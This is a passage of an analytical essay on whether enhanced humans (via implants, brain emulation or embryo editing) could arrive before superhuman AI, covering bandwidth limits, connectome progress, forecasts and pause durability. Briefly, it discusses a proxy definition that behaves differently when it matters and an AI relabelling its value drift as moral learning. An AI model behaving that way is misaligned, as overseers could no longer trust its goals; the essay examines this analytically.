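Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, has the most publicized program. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes on thin, flexible threads. Reuters reported that the company had 21 trial participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. By November it had more than 30, Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, and American regulators had allowed it to start a large trial of the kind that usually precedes an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental.

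Some participants in Neuralink's trials now control a cursor about as well as people with working hands. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an enthusiast site's account of a company update, gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the normal range for a mouse and reports that one participant passed 10 in his first week. Others have typed at 40 words a minute, and Neuralink is aiming for 140, the speed of conversation.

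The evidence on memory and reasoning is much thinner. In 2018, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues tested 25 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. A program stimulated a patient's brain whenever its activity suggested that the patient was failing to memorize a word, and this improved recall by 15%. In 2016, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues had stimulated memory regions in 49 patients without timing it to brain activity, and the patients' memory got worse. In 2023, Nicholas Schiff and colleagues reported on five people with lasting effects of brain injury. Stimulation deep in the brain made them about a third faster, on average, at a test of switching attention between numbers and letters.

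All of these people had epilepsy or brain injuries, and helping a damaged brain work more normally is different from taking a healthy one beyond its usual range. Nobody has reported a controlled trial in which an implant made a healthy person better at reasoning. Such a trial would be hard to get approved, because it would mean brain surgery on people who don't need it.

### The bandwidth objection

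Musk hopes Neuralink will eventually let humans live in symbiosis with AI. He has said people have a "bandwidth problem" because communicating through their fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behavior carries only about 10 bits of information per second, whichever part of the body produces it, so fingers may not be what slows people down. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

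A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about 1 bit of information on average, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. This rate excludes how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't affect the text.

To separate perception from movement, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One champion studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Other activities give similar results.

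| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Fast typing | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognizing objects at a glance | 30–50 |

The light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain takes in a huge amount of data but uses only a tiny part of it to decide what to do. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes connected them, so he could just use a telephone.

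By their method, the typing implant's 22 words a minute come to 1.8 bits per second, and Neuralink's goal of 140 words a minute comes to about 12. The cursor scores are calculated differently, based on hitting targets on a screen. Reaching 140 words a minute would greatly improve the life of someone who cannot speak, but it would only let them communicate as fast as other people.

Faster output would also do little for philosophers. Suppose a philosopher spends 1,000 hours on a 10,000-word article. Typing it at 120 words a minute takes 83 minutes, so an implant that transmitted the finished text instantly would save about 0.14% of the time.

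The exact rate is disputed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives about 18 bits per second for text, 35 for speech and 52 for cognition. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, considers the estimate airtight for conscious tasks but thinks that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle puts the upper limit for perception and behavior at 50 bits per second. His article appears on the website of Paradromics, an implant maker with a commercial interest in a higher number. Even 50 bits per second is only slightly more than the table gives for speech.

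A larger problem is that the estimate measures how fast people make decisions, which is a poor guide to how good the decisions are. Choosing among 32 legal chess moves produces 5 bits, so a grandmaster who thinks for ten minutes before moving has a rate of 0.008 bits per second, far lower than that of a beginner who moves at once. The bandwidth objection is therefore strong against the idea that a faster connection would make people wiser, but it doesn't apply to an implant that improved the thinking before a decision.

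Zheng and Meister point out that thinking itself is limited, because people can follow only one line of thought at a time. Even grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. An implant that let someone pursue a hundred lines at once would be a real enhancement, but nobody knows how to remove the limit because its cause in the brain is unknown.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) separates three quantities that people tend to confuse: how much the electrodes can record, how much software can decode, and how much the user can choose and confirm as their intended message. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second for its implant, but this benchmark measures the device, and a user would still have to form and approve each message. A speech implant may detect a word that the user is only reading, or has considered and rejected. Jiang expects more electrodes to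 bring real but diminishing gains. Existing measurements all come from people acting through their bodies, so Jiang leaves open whether the brain contains a faster stream of thought that an implant could reach.

### Linking brains and adding tissue

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would help much with creative philosophical work, because he thinks nobody knows how to write programs that transform neural signals in a way the brain could use. Calculators and AI assistants help people think, but people can already use them on a screen.

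He sees more promise in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, because neurons tend to organize themselves usefully around whatever they are connected to. Electrodes and wires could add long-range connections within one brain or link two people's brains. Surgeons might also connect a brain to lab-grown tissue, or transplant more than 100 million new neurons into the brain.

Benson-Tilsen guesses that an implant linking parts of one brain would need more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and electrodes tend to kill the neurons where they go in. He thinks linking two people's brains is worth trying because it might take a hundredth as many connections, but he isn't sure it would make people much better at philosophy. Two philosophers can already talk to each other, so a direct link might mainly save them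 the trouble of putting thoughts into words.

Zheng and Meister's estimate doesn't rule any of this out. A single neuron in the cortex can carry about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person's behavior, so far more information moves within the brain than comes out of it.

There is some indirect medical evidence on how much such connections matter. About 200 million nerve fibers join the two halves of the brain. Surgeons have cut them in some people with severe epilepsy, and the patients' IQ scores usually changed little. People born without these fibers often have normal IQs, but they tend to struggle with complex and unfamiliar problems. Long-range connections may therefore matter for the kind of reasoning that philosophy requires, even if their absence has little effect on IQ scores. No one knows whether an adult brain could learn to use a million new ones.

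Transplants raise the same difficulty. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay, who had researched these methods for several years, warned that it is very hard to wire new neurons correctly into an adult brain, and that wrongly connected neurons are a bigger problem than having too few.

### How brain emulation would work

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any method, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer.

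The distinction matters for philosophy because a simulation of a philosopher could defend her published views indefinitely without showing whether she would change her mind after another century of thought. Finding that out would require the process that produced her views.

Building an emulation would take five steps:

1. Researchers record the activity of the living brain to learn how its neurons behave.
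2. After death, they preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and image each slice with an electron microscope.
3. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. People correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
4. Modelers write equations for when each neuron fires, how strongly each synapse transmits and how its strength changes with use.
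5. A computer runs the equations, with a real or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

Since scanning destroys the brain, emulation would help people alive today only if a copy running after someone's death counts as that person. Whether it does is one of the questions supporters of deferral want to leave open.

### How far emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Progress depends heavily on brain size. In the table, the neuron totals for the fly, mouse and human are standard round figures, and most of the rest comes from their report.

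| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | Crawling and simple responses to the surroundings |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for the adult brain | Circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | Activity in small areas of cortex |
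| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, with 104 fully checked neurons | No individual's brain; only human-scale tests with simplified neurons |

The fruit fly results are the most impressive. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole fly brain from its wiring diagram. They gave every neuron the same simple equation and set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons make a real fly extend its mouthparts to eat. Wiring alone explains a good deal of some behaviors. But the model's connections never change, so a simulated fly could not remember where it had found sugar.

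The mouse project published its results in 2025. Its researchers recorded tens of thousands of neurons in about 0.2% of a mouse's brain while the mouse watched videos, then sliced that piece and mapped its wiring. Modelers need data on both wiring and activity from the same animal to learn how wiring determines activity, but such data are extremely rare.

Mapping brains has become far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. The worm connectome took 15 years and appeared in 1986. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mapping a human brain for $10 billion would require reducing the cost to about 12 cents per neuron, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of small fish because they are larger and more complicated. AI has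 cut tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, so further large cost reductions are plausible. Storage is also an obstacle, because images of one human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes), though compression could shrink this a great deal.

Recording a brain's activity may be harder than mapping its structure, because researchers can take years to image dead tissue but have to record a living brain quickly and without harming it. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, even in the worm. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or roughly 1%. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Their proposed alternative, which nobody has yet shown to work, is to learn in small animals how structure determines activity, then infer how a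 human brain's neurons behave from its structure alone.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for 40 years but still cannot emulate the worm. One reason is that neurons also communicate outside their synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to other cells. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these small signaling molecules. Researchers stimulated individual worm neurons and measured the effect on others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring diagram predicted.

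Electron microscope images show little of this chemistry. They also show little about which receptors a synapse has, and therefore how strongly it acts. The brain's non-neuronal cells and hormones may matter too. No one knows which of these details an emulation could safely omit.

The most serious omission is learning, which changes the strength of connections, creates new ones and removes old ones. A wiring diagram records the connections at only one moment. Benson-Tilsen says scientists have some understanding of what happens in a neuron in less than a second, but know little about the slower processes that thinking depends on, which take more than about five seconds. He adds that most people working on emulation leave these processes aside because they already have enough problems.

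A brain emulation that could not learn might hold a conversation and still be useless for long reflection, because it could not build on its earlier arguments. It would at best resemble Henry Molaison, an American patient who lost the ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953. He remained intelligent and could reason about what was in front of him, but he forgot it soon after his attention moved on.

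Zanichelli and colleagues rate models by how long they can learn, from seconds to years, and by whether they behave correctly in situations unlike those used to build them. An emulation meant to settle population ethics would need the top rating on both scales and would have to keep it for centuries of simulated time. Small errors in the equations that are harmless over a minute could accumulate over centuries. Current models of the worm's neural activity make accurate predictions for about 20 seconds.

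### What emulation would offer philosophy

A working emulation would immediately offer speed, copies and the ability to repeat a line of thought from the same starting point, but it would be no more intelligent than the person it copied. To make it more intelligent, researchers would have to find out by experiment which changes to the brain improve thinking.

Ten emulated copies of one philosopher, running at 100 times human speed, would do 1,000 person-years of thinking in a year, equal to 25 careers of 40 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain needs about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second. Scaling by the number of neurons gives about 10<sup>17</sup> for one human brain at normal speed, and 10<sup>20</sup> for the ten fast copies. In theory, 100,000 modern AI chips could supply that. Moving data between the chips would be harder. If the model advances in steps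 of one millisecond, running it 100 times faster leaves ten microseconds per step for all the chips to exchange signals.

The 1,000 person-years would be worth less than the same time from 25 different philosophers, because the copies would share the original's blind spots. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of n thinkers have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their estimates is as accurate as averaging those of

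n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent thinkers. With a correlation of 0.8, ten copies are worth 1.2 independent thinkers, and a thousand copies are worth 1.25. Ten different people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7. The copies would still be useful for work that they can divide up, such as exploring different branches of an argument. For checking conclusions, it would be better to emulate several people who disagree.

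The most valuable feature of brain emulation might be that researchers could repeat an experiment on the same person. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had to give their moral dilemmas in different orders to different groups of philosophers. With an emulation, researchers could restore one philosopher to the same saved state, change the order and see whether her verdict changed. They could also run a long deliberation a hundred times with different books, colleagues or opening arguments. If 95 runs reached the same conclusion, it would not depend much on which of these she happened to encounter, although it could still depend on her temperament. If the runs split evenly, she would learn that her conclusion did depend on what she encountered, which no ordinary philosopher can find out about her own judgment.

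But these experiments presuppose answers to some of the questions they are meant to help with. If an emulation is conscious, restarting it from a saved state may end one life and begin another, and running it a hundred times would create a hundred people with their own interests. Someone who wants to defer the question of whether digital minds are conscious therefore has a reason not to run emulations, or to run them only under conditions that would be acceptable if they are conscious.

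### Christiano's proposal

In 2012 Paul Christiano, later a leading AI alignment researcher, suggested a way to use an emulated person without running the emulation. His essay *A formalization of indirect normativity*, like Coherent Extrapolated Volition, is about what goal to give a powerful AI.

Christiano proposes defining the AI's goal as the output of an imaginary process. The definition begins with a mathematical description of a particular person's brain. It places that person in a simple virtual world with an extremely powerful computer and as much time as they want. They can study, make copies of themselves, simulate other people to consult and build better tools for thinking. Eventually they write down a goal, and the AI's instructions are to pursue whatever they would write.

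No machine could run this process in full, but the AI only has to reason about how it would end, much as a mathematician can tell that 2 to the power of 10<sup>100</sup> ends in a 6 without calculating it. Early on, the AI might be confident only that the person would not want humanity killed, which would be enough to rule out many actions. It could work out finer points, such as the right theory of population ethics, when a decision depended on them.

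The proposal also requires less neuroscience than a working emulation. Christiano suggested collecting a large amount of data about a person's brain and defining the person as, roughly, the simplest mathematical model that fits the data. The definition could then be exact even if nobody could calculate with it.

This shortcut also creates a weakness, because the simplest model that fits the data might not be the person. Christiano later described how such a definition could pick out something that matches the recorded data perfectly but behaves differently when it matters. Even with the right model, thousands of years in a virtual world might change the person's values or damage their mind. The result could also depend on who was chosen, because Christiano's scheme gives the task to one person, who might not consult everyone else, whereas Yudkowsky's would take everyone into account. Both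 schemes still require solving alignment.

### How emulation research could speed up AI

*Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that emulated or enhanced human brains would avoid the alignment problem entirely if they came before general AI. A commenter replied that most people expect neither emulation nor powerful implants to come first.

Trying to emulate the human brain might bring general AI closer. Benson-Tilsen warns that even partial success could be a major and extremely dangerous advance in AI. Long before anyone can copy a particular person, researchers might discover how the brain learns so much from so little experience. AI developers could use that discovery without copying anyone's memories or values. The resulting programs could be larger than any human brain, and developers could copy them at will. Bostrom similarly suggested in *Superintelligence*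 that a push toward emulation might produce brain-inspired AI first.

The danger was probably greater when Bostrom wrote in 2014, because developers have since built very capable AI with little help from neuroscience. But today's language models still train on far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, so a learning method as efficient as the brain's would be very valuable to their developers.

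If an AI pause stopped companies from training larger models but left neuroscience alone, emulation research could become the main legal way to make progress toward general AI. A pause meant to allow time for human enhancement would therefore need rules about which brain models researchers may build and publish. Those rules would be hard to write because the same discovery about learning could help to treat dementia, complete an emulation or train a better AI. Gene editing, embryo selection and implants carry much less of this risk because nobody can copy an enhanced person onto a server.

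## Whether enhanced people could arrive in time

Anyone who uses embryo selection or gene editing to produce enhanced philosophers has to wait for the babies to grow up. There are four stages between starting such a program and getting answers from it.

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Developing the technology | 5–30 |
| Pregnancy | 1 |
| Growing up | 20 |
| Doing the work | 10 |
| Total | 36–61 |

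A program that began in 2027 would finish between 2063 and 2088. These dates assume that enhanced people would need ten years to work on the questions, which is a guess, since some of the questions have been open for two thousand years. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow enhanced researchers "years or decades" for alignment alone. If the work took thirty years, the program would finish between 2083 and 2108.

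### How long the technology would take

In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen guessed that with roughly $200 million to $1 billion, researchers could have a technique for strong enhancement within 5 or 10 years. The technique would combine laboratory-made eggs or sperm with repeated editing, repeated selection or chromosome selection. On his figures, the work would end between 2063 and 2068. He expects regulatory obstacles, however, and few users at first.

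Hardly any of that money exists yet. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give at most $4 million in 2026, and at that rate it would take 50 years to spend $200 million. But medical researchers pay for some of the same biology for their own reasons. For example, Tangermann (2026) reported in June, in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

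Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years. He adds at least 20 years for the children to grow up and more time for them to solve particular problems, for a total of at least 40 to 50 years, even at full speed.

Much of the gap between the two estimates arises because the two men are timing different things. Millidge is estimating when an industry could produce millions of enhanced people a year, so his requirements include artificial wombs. As far as he knows, nobody has used one to take even an animal embryo from fertilization to birth. A program to produce a few thousand researchers could do without artificial wombs. Benson-Tilsen is estimating when the first method will work, which could be many years before parents can buy it.

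Neither estimate includes a trial generation. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay thought that doctors would have to see lightly modified children reach adulthood in good health before trying for gains of even 20 or 30 IQ points. That would add 21 years and move the range to 2084–2109. The commenter's own figure was about 50 years, which he called a wild guess.

Benson-Tilsen thinks such a trial is probably unnecessary, because billions of living people already carry the relevant variants and scientists can test the laboratory techniques in animals. This argument is reasonable for the variants but weaker for the techniques. Healthy mice would not prove that a new way of making human eggs is safe, and regulators would probably want to follow some children born this way for years before allowing many more.

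### Methods for adults

A method for enhancing adults would skip pregnancy and childhood, so it could take 21 years longer to develop than the genetic technology and still lead to answers on the same date.

People have published dates for such methods, but the record is poor. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said his team could build a working model of a human brain within ten years. In 2017 Elon Musk said people without disabilities would be able to use a Neuralink implant in about eight to ten years, or by about 2027. The implant is still in trials with paralyzed people. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, wrote in 2005 that the end of the 2030s was a conservative date for uploading a human brain. Markram and Musk were promoting their own projects. Kurzweil relied mainly on trends in computing and scanning, which don't show when anyone will understand how a brain learns.

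Benson-Tilsen gives no date, but he expects adult enhancement to take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He would probably leave genetics to join such an effort. He expects slow progress partly because experiments on adults yield so little data. Geneticists can learn from everyone who has ever taken an IQ test and given a DNA sample, but a researcher who tries a new brain implant on a volunteer waits a year for one data point. The volunteer may also have improved just by practicing the intelligence test. Animal experiments help little because nobody has a measure of animal intelligence that carries over to people.

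He also suspects that an enhanced adult might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking before the benefit showed. A project that needed ten consecutive two-year experiments would take 20 years even with unlimited money. He thinks brain emulation would take longer than the genetic route.

### When forecasters expect superhuman AI

AI forecasters are mostly arguing about the next few years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human researchers than employ the world's best without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

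Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. They then extended several trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and most of the resulting dates fell between early 2027 and mid-2028.

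These forecasts change quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier report by the same group, one member's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

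Others expect slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The commenter who guessed that enhancement would take 50 years expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that. At the slow end of both ranges, superintelligence would arrive in 30 years, six years before the fastest genetic program would finish.

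The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades because people and organizations adopt new tools slowly. If they are right, enhanced people might arrive in time. But the questions would also be much less urgent, since ordinary philosophers and institutions would have the same decades to work on them.

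Recent AI forecasts have mostly underestimated progress, though skepticism about them is sensible. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Without a pause in AI development, enhanced people would arrive before superintelligence only if today's forecasters were wrong by decades.

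### Benson-Tilsen's reply

In 2026 Benson-Tilsen answered the objection that AI is coming too soon for enhancement to matter. He accepts that genetic enhancement is almost useless if general AI arrives within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone should be very confident that it will. He thinks current systems get most of their ability from copying what people have already worked out, need far more examples than people do, and are worse at inventing good new concepts. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because that research was never held back by the work of writing code.

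METR's estimate counts against that last point because it concerns the overall pace of progress, not just the speed of coding. But the estimate is rough and covers only one company, and fast progress now doesn't show that current methods can reach superintelligence.

The more original part of his reply is a calculation. Suppose the chance that dangerous AI arrives is 5% in each year that it hasn't arrived yet, which puts the median less than 14 years away. Suppose also that enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, and that extra funding could bring this forward to year 40. The gain is the chance that the AI would have arrived between those years:

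0.95<sup>40</sup> − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 5%

At a yearly chance of 10%, the median is less than seven years away and the gain is still about 1%. Benson-Tilsen considers reducing extinction risk by even one percentage point very valuable, particularly in a field where a newcomer might be the third person to work in it rather than the three-thousandth.

The result depends heavily on assuming a constant yearly chance. At 30% a year, the gain is less than one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. But people who think AI is close are rarely certain of it. Suppose someone puts 80% probability on a yearly chance of 30% and 20% on a yearly chance of 2%. Bringing enhancement forward gains almost nothing in the first case and 8 percentage points in the second, so the overall gain is about 1.6 points. Someone who averaged the two yearly rates first would get about a thousandth of a point and wrongly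 conclude that enhancement was pointless.

His argument therefore works for anyone who takes the possibility of slow AI progress seriously, even if they think it unlikely. It makes a good case for spending some money on enhancement but a much weaker one for relying on it, because nearly all the benefit comes from scenarios in which AI progress is slow. The calculation also assumes that enhanced people succeed as soon as they are ready. If they had a one-in-three chance of success, the 5% gain would fall to under 2%.

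### Why most defenders want a pause

If AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, as in Benson-Tilsen's own example, there is a 16% chance that it won't arrive within the 36 years that the fastest genetic program needs, and a 4% chance that it won't arrive within 61 years. With those odds, the plan needs some way to delay AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want their proposed AI shutdown to come first, say that making people smarter than Einstein won't help anyone survive 2028 or 2032.

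Benson-Tilsen also supports a pause, but he asks what people would do with it, since a pause without a long-term plan only delays the problem. He points out that for someone with only one long-term solution, having it ready a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

The pause would have to survive many changes of government. If it has a constant yearly chance h of collapsing, it lasts n years with probability (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>.

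| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 36 years | Lasts 61 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 83% | 74% |
| 1% | 70% | 54% |
| 2% | 48% | 29% |
| 5% | 16% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.2% |

A 90% chance of lasting 36 years requires a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.3%, or one collapse every 340 years on average. Arms control treaties offer a rough comparison. The US-Soviet treaty limiting missile defenses lasted 30 years, and the one banning intermediate-range missiles lasted 31. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

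The real risk of collapse would probably change over time. Governments can detect large training runs by their chips, electricity and heat, but Benson-Tilsen notes that theoretical work on new kinds of AI needs only ordinary computers and conversation. If that work continued during the pause, building a superintelligence would get cheaper every year and the ban would become harder to enforce. But a collapse would not always be fatal, because governments might restore the pause before anyone finished a superintelligence, or enhanced people might already be old enough to help.

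### What politicians were offering in late 2026

Support for slowing down grew quickly in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that the world did not yet have the technical and governance tools to do this. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another.

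The companies did not stop unilaterally. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, explained that the companies' proposals depended on rivals cooperating and, to some extent, on government regulation. Competition, profit and President Trump's opposition were obstacles.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the bill in Congress that comes closest to what defenders of deferral want. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban superintelligence with no stated end date and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill would apply only in the United States, though it would instruct officials to seek international agreements.

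By December, members of Congress had put forward three more detailed proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let a federal testing center limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to order emergency halts. Most of its other measures would start after 18 months, so even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. The act was still a discussion draft, with one Republican among its sponsors.

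Agreements between the United States and China were narrower. In September the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

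Nobody in power was offering a 36-year halt. The measures under discussion might gain months or a few years, and might create the inspectors and legal powers that a longer pause would need.

### Using AI to speed up the biology

The narrow AI systems that Yudkowsky and Soares would still allow might speed up work on enhancement. If they made the development stage ten times faster, it would take six months to three years instead of 5 to 30 years. Pregnancy, growing up and the work itself would still take 31 years, so the program would finish between about 2058 and 2061. AI could save decades if the technology is hard to develop, but only about five years if Benson-Tilsen is right that development could be quick.

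AI could speed up enhancement of adults more than genetic programs, because most of the time needed to enhance adults goes into research. If AI found a method by 2035, the enhanced adults might finish ten years of work by 2045, before any genetic program could. But an AI that understood the brain well enough to redesign it might be close to the kind of system the pause was meant to prevent. Millidge argues that if scientists learned enough to monitor and edit human minds, they could probably also upload them or write the brain's algorithms into software. He concludes that enhanced people would come before general AI in a surprisingly narrow range of scenarios.

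### Enhanced people as AI researchers

Some enhanced people might choose to build AI once they grew up. Benson-Tilsen expects added talent to help AI development more than alignment, partly because AI development allows quick experiments and its work is easy to divide. He adds that it can borrow from nearby fields. Faster chips, better algorithms and discoveries about the brain all make it easier to build some kind of mind, but they help much less with building a safe one. Enhanced people would speed up those fields too.

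Money and status would attract enhanced people to AI companies too. Benson-Tilsen observes that many talented people have joined these companies despite loud warnings about the danger, and he expects enhanced children to grow up with the same incentives. The companies might recruit enhanced people aggressively, or hurry to finish their work before enhanced people could stop or replace them. Regulation would speed up less than AI development, since it depends on legislators' time and on patiently persuading the public, most of whom would not be enhanced.

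Even if enhanced people sped up alignment research and AI development equally, alignment might not be solved in time. Suppose that at the present rate, superintelligence is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If enhanced people double the speed of both, superintelligence arrives in 10 years and the solution in 20. For the solution to come first, alignment research would have to speed up more than twice as much as AI development. The doubling would also leave governments 10 years instead of 20 to write and enforce rules.

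Benson-Tilsen lists these arguments to test his own position, and some of them worry him, but he favors enhancement. He thinks alignment lacks insight much more than it lacks money or staff, and that enhanced people could supply it. They might also find ways to strengthen a ban, or improve society's decisions enough that few people would want to take the risk. He still expects enhancement to give companies less of an excuse to build superintelligence, although he presumes this effect is not very large.

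If there is a pause, these arguments depend on whether enhanced adults would make it more or less likely to collapse. In the fastest genetic program, they would start work after 26 years. With a 1% yearly risk of collapse throughout, the pause would have a 70% chance of lasting all 36 years. If the risk rose to 5% once they started work, because some of them worked on AI, that chance would drop to 46%. If they helped enforce the pause and cut the risk to 0.2%, the chance would rise only to 75%, because most of the danger would have come while they were still growing up.

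## Whether enhanced people would keep the values they started with

Suppose enhanced people arrive in time and spend ten years deciding what to do with the galaxies. They report that humanity should painlessly kill everyone now alive and use the resources to run digital minds, which would be happier and far more numerous. Nobody else can find a mistake in their reasoning, and they could be right under a moral theory that judges outcomes by total welfare. But their conclusion contradicts perhaps the firmest moral conviction people have, that killing billions of innocent people is wrong.

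If enhanced people come to hold different values, they may have learned something that other people cannot yet see. They may instead have undergone value drift, a change in what a person or group cares about that they would not have endorsed beforehand and that better understanding does not justify.

### Learning or drift

A conclusion can be shocking and still be right. *Value drift threat models*, an essay mostly about AI, warns that an AI that noticed its values changing might call the change correct moral reasoning. Modern societies describe their own shift from accepting slavery to abhorring it that way, though many slaveholders of 1700 would have called it corruption.

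Waiting for enhanced thinkers achieves nothing if people reject every conclusion they dislike, because the thinkers can then only confirm what people already believed. But if people accept every conclusion, they have no protection against enhanced thinkers whose values have changed for the worse.

Whether a change in values counts as learning may depend on how it came about. In *Human Genetic Enhancements*, Bostrom suggests that people with greater capacities may discover values far higher than any we can now grasp. He adds that these could still depend on our present dispositions, and cites the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were perfectly acquainted with it. On this theory, adopting a new value counts as learning if your present self would embrace it after getting to know it. But only enhanced people could get to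 know it, so everyone else would have to take their word for it.

A probability calculation shows when it would be reasonable to believe enhanced people who reject a moral view. Suppose they detect a mistaken view 90% of the time, and there is some chance that drift would lead them to reject a correct one. The table shows how likely the view is to be wrong, given that they have rejected it.

| Chance the view was wrong, before they reported | If the drift risk is 1% | If the drift risk is 0.01% |
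|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 90% |

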